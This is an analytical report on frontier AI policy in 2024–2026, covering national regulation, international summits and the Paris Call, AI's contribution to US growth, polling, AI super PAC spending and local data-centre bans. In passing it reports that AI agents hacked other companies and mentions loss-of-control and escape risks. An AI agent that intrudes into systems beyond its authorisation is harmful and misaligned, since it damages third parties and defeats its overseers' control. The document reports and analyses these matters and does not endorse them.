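Labour won Britain's 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, but did not name a bill. Ministers postponed the legislation in early 2025, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. That June they delayed it by at least another year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

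The growth policy moved much faster. In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. These included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and special zones where data centres would get planning permission and electricity sooner. Both policies came from the same government, so the difference in speed is fairly good evidence of its priorities.

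Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body with considerable expertise that tests frontier models. But it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

In March 2024 India's technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering untested AI models to the public, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups protested. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 state that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", and that a separate AI law is not needed at present. India does regulate some uses of AI. Since February 2026, for example, platforms have had to label synthetic images, audio and video.

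Japan and South Korea both have AI laws, but neither carries penalties large enough to deter a big company. Japan's law, passed in May 2025, contains no penalties. South Korea's took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before collecting any fines. In Europe, the maximum fine for the same kind of company could reach billions of dollars.

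### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was mostly about danger. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They committed to cooperate on research and testing but set no limits on anyone's models.

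In Seoul the following May, 16 companies went further than the governments had. They promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold.

The hosts at Bletchley had called their meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce investments. The final statement included safety as only one of seven qualities, calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". It also listed "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" as a priority. About 60 countries signed, including China and India.

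The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance had just warned the summit against excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that both had turned against safety rules, although Britain's also suited a government that wanted good relations with Trump.

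The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted the most signatures, with endorsements from nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain. It supports "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but focuses on access, skills and economic benefit, and the initiatives it lists are voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that the text committed its signatories to little.

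### The appeals of autumn 2026

Safety returned to the diplomatic agenda after the American executives asked for a slowdown in September. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded on 16 September by warning that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Five days later, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

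President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Macron later claimed 18 heads of state and government. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign on 9 November, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

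Developers made the most concrete promise, which was to build mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use" and not only after release. They also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase that gives a reluctant company wide discretion. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. Both groups agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format.

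Signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That promise may matter in the EU, but it means very little in a country without such standards. The signatories did not agree on a common limit for acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as weak. The shutdown promise is still useful because a government would need a working switch to halt a training run in an emergency, but the call does not specify when anyone must use the switch.

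Guterres made his last major appeal on the subject at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, calling for a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He asked member states to "begin discussions" on it, according to the UN's own report, carried by allAfrica (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he wanted the framework developed within a year. The next day he repeated the substance of the appeal to the Security Council and added that accountability must extend to the companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

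The appeal is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The Barbados summit issued its own call to action, but used it to ask governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Many governments complain that they have too little AI. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI governance dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

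### Does any of them limit speed?

Guterres told the Barbados summit that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". No government discussed here has put that principle into law.

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once a company sells a model, it is accountable for how it made that model. But a company that kept a strong model for its own researchers and used it to build the next one could probably avoid most of the duties. Recursive self-improvement would be fastest in that situation. China's generative AI rules also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. South Korea imposes duties to manage risk but does not regulate the time between models, and Britain, India and Japan have no binding frontier rules that could slow a developer down.

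The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a brake on AI development. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Those risks include loss of control and help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. A company that took this commitment seriously might have to stop training for months. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, and if its tests show that a model meets them, it may proceed as fast as it likes.

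Most of these governments could do little on their own about the speed of AI development, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. They do control access to their customers. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before entering a market, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Either condition would give smaller countries some influence over how companies behave, but not over how fast those companies train their next models.

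## How much economic growth is at stake?

Politicians who defend fast AI development on economic grounds may mean any of three kinds of growth. The first comes from building data centres, which raises output now. The second comes from workers producing more per hour, if AI helps them do so. The third would come from future systems taking over research, which might raise output far more. Slowing frontier AI would affect each kind differently, so a figure for one is a poor guide to what a slowdown would cost.

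### Building data centres

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other terms already include them. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, $70 million of it on servers from Taiwan and $30 million on American builders and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so American GDP rises by the $30 million that Americans produced. Importing the servers doesn't harm the American economy, but their production counts towards Taiwan's GDP.

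Growth also depends on the change in spending, not its level. If the company spends $100 million again next year, that spending adds nothing to next year's growth.

The national accounts have no separate category for AI. Duarte points out in *How Much Does US Growth Depend on AI Investment?* that a server that trains a language model is counted in the same category as one that runs a payroll. Duarte, who works for an asset manager's research institute, estimates AI-related investment at 2.3 to 8.2 per cent of American GDP. The low figure covers only hardware, while the high one adds software, all research and development, data centre buildings, and electricity and communications networks.

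Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), three Federal Reserve economists, use one of the more careful methods in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, scaling the trade figures down because some of those goods go to consumers. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), by this method AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 per cent annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third. The same method gives only 0.14 points for the previous quarter, because imports offset most of the investment.

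In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, also attributes about a third of growth to AI. He compared the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out jumps in imports. Computers and software accounted for 44 per cent of growth before he subtracted imports and 36 per cent afterwards. He rounded down because some of that spending has nothing to do with AI. Duarte found a contribution of 0.14 percentage points over the same twelve months, only 7 per cent of growth.

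| Estimate | Period | Points of growth before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | about 0.9 | about 0.8 |
| Duarte, hardware and software | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Duarte, broadest definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

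Knightley and Duarte disagree mainly about imports, for which Knightley subtracts about 0.2 points and Duarte 0.56. Chip prices had surged, and Knightley used an index of electronic component prices to remove the increase, so he counted less growth in the quantity of imports. That probably explains much of the difference, though an American index of component prices may not track the prices of finished servers from Taiwan well. Duarte thinks the true figure lies between his estimates with and without the import adjustment.

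The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI investment may have contributed little to this on balance. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that some of those imports came early because companies were stocking up before a 15 per cent tariff took effect on 4 December.

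Some estimates are much larger. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that technology investment made up 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025, but his figure does not account for imports and covers a period when the rest of the economy was weak. The 2026 estimates are more consistent with a contribution of 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year.

Even these estimates assume that the builders and the money would otherwise have been idle. But as Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase said in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*, "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged." *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that businesses in some areas cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Home building shrank at an annual rate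 of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter while investment in computers grew at 37.4 per cent, according to initial estimates reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

If AI companies built less, some construction workers could build houses instead. Commerzbank doubts that other sectors would make up the difference, because business investment outside information technology has been shrinking for some time. But AI companies may have caused part of that decline by bidding up wages, the price of materials and perhaps interest rates.

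### Using AI at work

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and in the long run it largely determines how much people can earn. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American productivity had risen 2.1 per cent in a year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It revised the figure to 2.4 per cent on 8 December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. AI can explain only part of the improvement, since nearly half of the period came before ChatGPT was released.

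The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

- AI could affect about 20 per cent of work tasks.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all work.
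- On each of those tasks AI would save about 27 per cent of the labour cost. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

Acemoglu's estimate is small because each step in his calculation removes most of what the previous one left. Economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to automate about 25 per cent of work tasks, over five times Acemoglu's share, and expected workers whose tasks were automated to find other productive work. They forecast a gain of about 9 per cent over the decade. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The dispute is therefore mostly about the inputs rather than the economics.

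Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. He took the savings from experiments with early chatbots, and the 23 per cent from a study of computer vision. He also left out discoveries made by AI, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. AI systems can now carry out long software tasks on their own, and companies have more reason to use them. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of American workers were already using generative AI in August 2025.

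His conclusion has held up better than his inputs. Soto and colleagues compared industries by how much of their work AI can do. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but they did not find that the gap had clearly widened. A programmer who writes code 10 per cent faster does not make the company 10 per cent more productive if the code then waits a week for approval. Many companies that use AI use it only lightly, and earlier technologies of this kind took years to show up in the statistics.

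No one can yet confirm or refute Acemoglu's forecast from the national figures either. A gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, and the bureau's revision between November and December was more than four times that. Goldman forecasts a gain of almost one point a year, which should eventually be visible in the figures if the forecast is right.

### Automating research

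Hopes for much faster growth rest instead on research, which produces the new ideas that raise living standards in the long run. Each advance tends to take more work than the last. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Countries have kept growing partly by training more researchers, but they can only do that slowly.

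AI systems that do research would remove that limit, because a company could add them as fast as it could add chips. Suppose that 1 per cent more research effort raises the level of technology by a quarter of a per cent. If the research workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by about 1 per cent a year. If AI lets research effort double every year, technology improves by about 19 per cent a year (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). Some of the new ideas would also make AI better, and the richer economy could buy more chips and robots, so growth might keep accelerating. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined the case for 30 per cent annual growth, about ten times the recent growth rate of the world economy.

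Doubling research effort each year is an extreme assumption, but less so than it sounds. Korinek and McKelvey estimate in *Measuring the AI economy* that American AI computing capacity more than tripled annually in 2024 and 2025. However, only some of that capacity is used for research, and it cannot keep growing this fast forever.

Critics object that research has bottlenecks. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four of them in the laboratory and six in trials on patients. An AI that did the laboratory work in a day would still leave six years of trials. More generally, if AI makes a share *s* of the work instant and free but cannot help with the rest, output can rise at most by a factor of

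1 / (1 − *s*)

Essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit economic growth, however good machines become at everything else. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument formally in 2017. Automating half of the work can at most double output, while automating 90 per cent can multiply it by at most ten, and automating 99 per cent by at most a hundred.

There is already some evidence for bottlenecks. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew more than twentyfold in each of those two years, yet national productivity rose at close to its usual rate. But AI started from a very small share of the economy, so this is weak evidence of what would happen once AI did a large part of the work.

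Bottlenecks would prevent instant abundance, but the gains from AI could still be large. If AI took over half of all work within ten years and output doubled, growth would average 7 per cent a year, over three times the American rate in the year to mid-2026. Researchers can also work around some bottlenecks, for example by replacing a slow experiment with a simulation, though nobody knows how much this would help in medicine or manufacturing. Growth of this size is worth taking seriously, but the argument for it is much too weak for a government to rely on in its budget.

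### Who has gained so far

Shareholders have clearly gained. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has risen 90 per cent since ChatGPT's release, and American households' financial assets have grown from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, according to Knightley. The top fifth of households by income hold 72 per cent of the country's wealth.

Workers' pay and benefits fell to 52.7 per cent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Output per hour rose 2.4 per cent over the year, while hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent after inflation. AI may have contributed to the fall, but workers' share had been declining since about 2000.

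The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers believe the shortfall comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

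They caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The decline also began in April 2023, when GPT-4 was one month old, so GPT-4 can hardly have started it. Their evidence on young workers points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level postings were 3 to 8 per cent below their average for 2021 to 2026, while they barely changed in the economy as a whole.

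Employers' own explanations for job cuts are less reliable. They cited AI for 112,713 announced cuts, 24 per cent of the total, according to figures Knightley quotes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. But the firm warned that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors.

### What a slowdown would reduce

A government could slow frontier development without limiting what employers, hospitals or schools may do with existing models, and vice versa. Amodei's pacing plan would restrict development, while the EU's postponed rules on hiring and credit would restrict use.

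Slowing frontier AI would only slightly reduce the growth from using AI at work, at least for the first few years, because companies have barely begun to reorganise around the models they have. Some may even find it easier to invest in staff training and new software if the model they choose will not be obsolete in six months. The loss would grow over time, since stronger models would do tasks that current ones cannot and do others more cheaply.

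A slowdown would mainly delay the growth from automated research, which also carries the greatest risk of catastrophe. If development later resumed, most of this growth would still occur.

Data centre construction falls in between. Companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so a limit on training would free chips for customers. Companies would still buy fewer new chips if customers did not need all the freed ones. Duarte calculates that if AI investment stopped growing, American growth would fall by only about 0.14 percentage points, because imports would stop growing too. The loss would be larger if investment fell sharply. Hardware investment is 2.3 per cent of GDP and hardware imports are 1.6 per cent, so if both halved, the direct loss would be about 0.35 per cent of GDP, plus the lost construction work.

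Share prices are a bigger danger. Households save only 2.7 per cent of their disposable income, about half the average for 2000 to 2019, and Duarte thinks rising share prices are one reason. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that growing wealth accounted for about half of the 2 per cent growth in consumption in 2025. Consumption is roughly two-thirds of GDP, so if wealth merely stopped rising, growth could fall by about 0.7 points, five times Duarte's figure for investment.

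It is unclear how far a slowdown would push share prices down. Investors who bought shares because they expect superintelligence would presumably sell. But AI companies would save on training, and each model would earn money for longer before a rival replaced it. Chip designers such as Nvidia would not get these benefits. Shares could also crash without any slowdown. Commerzbank expects no crash in 2026 or 2027 but warns that investment booms usually end in a crisis, as the dot-com boom did in 2000.

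Debt would make a crash worse. Technology companies paid for the early data centres largely out of profits, but they have since borrowed heavily; Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. A company can cut its dividend when revenue falls short, but it still has to pay its lenders, and its ageing chips are poor collateral. Meta could cover such payments from advertising revenue, but a company that only rents out AI computing power could not, and its lenders would share the losses. A sudden pause would therefore be more dangerous financially than a limit announced a year ahead, which would give companies time to cancel orders and borrow less.

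## Do voters and industry money favour speed or restraint?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but in the November 2026 midterm elections they cared more about the cost of living. AI companies and investors paid for campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate and got little for their money. Voters were much more decisive about data centres, rejecting them in nearly every local ballot on the subject.

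### Why speed might be expected to win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and would be worth $50 to each of 260 million American adults. The public would gain $13 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to campaign for it for the sake of $50, especially since they would benefit whether or not they helped.

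AI seems to fit this pattern. The companies, their investors and the regions that host data centres gain now, whereas a catastrophe could harm anybody and may be years away. If Olson's account applies, we would expect the public to pay little attention to AI, most political donors to favour speed, and politicians to side with the donors.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, shortly after Amodei called for a slowdown. They asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole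 sample and must be larger for a single party, so the true share of Republicans who think AI is developing too fast may be below half.

People who say AI is developing too fast don't necessarily support limits on training frontier models. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Such limits might do nothing to protect his job.

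Poll questions resemble real policy choices more closely when they state a trade-off. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about 3,100 adults whether the priority should be keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The margin is large, but the question combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants.

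The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for this position. Its figure also combines people who never want superhuman AI developed with people who want proof of safety first, some of whom may expect that proof as soon as next year.

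Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If a pollster offered only "pause" and "carry on", those people would have to pick one, and either answer could get a majority.

Respondents in these polls did not have to weigh a slowdown against losing to China, the trade-off Trump describes. The September AP-NORC poll comes closest. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important. The ratings suggest the China argument persuades fewer people than Trump assumes,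 but they don't show how people would choose if a slowdown meant America lost its lead.

### How much voters care

Few voters seem to have put AI first. In October, 84 per cent of registered voters told the Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top. In an AP-NORC survey, living costs came well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

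In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 per cent named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living. The low figure for AI helps explain why Congress was in no hurry to act, though it might be higher now, because staff answered before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July and before the chief executives asked for a slowdown.

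Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to support. In the September poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject. Another 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A Pew Research Center survey in July found that 51 per cent agreed with neither party on AI policy. Superville and Tang report that Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety and jobs in September, only two months before the election.

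So the public does have a fairly strong opinion. This is still consistent with Olson's account, because the account predicts how much people will do for a cause, and most Americans have so far done little about the speed of AI.

### Lobbyists and super PACs

Companies also lobby Congress directly and must disclose what they spend on it. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million, but that total covers lobbying on all its business, including social media. These figures exclude informal access, such as the reported phone calls to Trump before he postponed his order on frontier models.

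Election spending was far larger. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two networks dominated, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

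The super PAC network Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network has routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

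Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it is spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for staff and advertising and spend more of its other money on campaigns.

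The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two-fifths of it on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law, and was running for Congress in the 12th District. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge's total for both is slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. The spending may still have frightened legislators elsewhere who were thinking of writing a similar law.

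The table lists some of the main races with AI money, drawing on Stan and on *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
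| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
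| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican); You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

White gives a lower figure for AI money in South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, who won there, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

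Democrats did well generally, so these results don't establish what voters think of AI regulation. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost. The Republicans backed by Public First in Alabama and by Leading the Future in South Carolina both lost.

High win rates would also have been weak evidence of influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI groups, took credit for winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups also preferred safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the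 groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. That money could still deter a legislator who faces a difficult primary in 2028. But Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Olson's account fits this evidence poorly because it treats the industry as one group with one interest. The industry split, and in the most expensive contest the side that wanted more regulation outspent the other by nearly two to one. Some donors presumably believe the technology is dangerous. Sacks would add that Anthropic expects to gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. Either motive can lead to the same donation, so the spending alone doesn't show which is stronger.

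Trump cancelled Biden's order seven months before Leading the Future existed, which also counts against the idea that the money simply bought the policy. If investors influenced that decision, they did it through earlier support and personal access. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Andreessen's firm as an ally of Trump.

### The revolt against data centres

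On 3 November, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add an extra review for industrial projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Ruddock counts thirteen states rather than 10.

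The measures varied a lot:

- Granville, Urbana, Piqua and two other Ohio communities banned data centres outright.
- Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, also in Ohio, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.
- Some Illinois communities backed a moratorium, meaning a temporary ban on building, while others voted on questions that were only advisory.
- A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

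Several Ohio measures passed with over 70 per cent of the vote. Organised opponents helped put many of them on the ballot, so voters in these places were probably more hostile to data centres than average. But broader polls had similar results. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and EconoTimes cites another poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

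Data centres bring investment, some jobs and property tax revenue. On the simplest version of the standard account, the regions that receive these benefits should lobby for more. But residents also get the noise, the demand for water and land, and the pressure on the electricity grid. These burdens fall on a few thousand neighbours who can all attend the same council meeting, and Olson would expect people to organise under those conditions. The risk that an AI system escapes human control does not fall on a local group that could organise in this way.

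Some incoming governors want to go further. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine have called for a statewide pause on construction. Gina Hinojosa in Texas had urged her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies for the first time since 1996, after campaigns about rising bills.

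### Would local bans slow frontier training?

Local bans have probably done little so far to slow frontier training. They mostly stop new building, and Ohio alone already has more than 200 operating data centres. A company that loses one site can look for another in the next county, another state or abroad. Training is easier to move than most computing because it does not need to be near customers, while real-time services benefit from being close to them.

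The 25-megawatt limit also leaves room for large training runs. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, 25 megawatts can run more than 16,000 chips, and 10,000 would be enough to pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold in a 100-day training run. But a leading company's largest cluster has far more than 16,000 chips, so such a company would go elsewhere or connect several smaller sites.

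Moving to another site may delay a company by a year or more, however, because sites with enough electricity are scarce and the company has to start again with a new landowner and utility. If Texas, Georgia and Ohio all stopped construction at once, the industry's computing power would grow more slowly.

Even then, companies might cut frontier training last. A company short of chips could raise its prices to customers and keep its next training run on schedule, especially if it feared falling behind a rival. A construction moratorium could therefore restrict the ordinary use of AI, where much of the near-term economic benefit lies, before it restricted the development that worries Amodei. It would also do nothing to make the resulting models safer. These bans are poorly suited to pacing frontier AI, but the people who voted for them were mostly trying to protect their towns and electricity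 bills, which the bans may do well.

### What the election changed in Congress

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping them in key races. The size of this effect is unclear. Ruddock, who welcomes the opposition to data centres, points out that one issue rarely decides a statewide campaign and that voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement.

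From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees, so they will decide which bills get a hearing and be able to compel company executives to testify. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's warning that technology chiefs would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Testimony and subpoenas could make public the kind of internal safety warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed. State AI laws are also more likely to survive.

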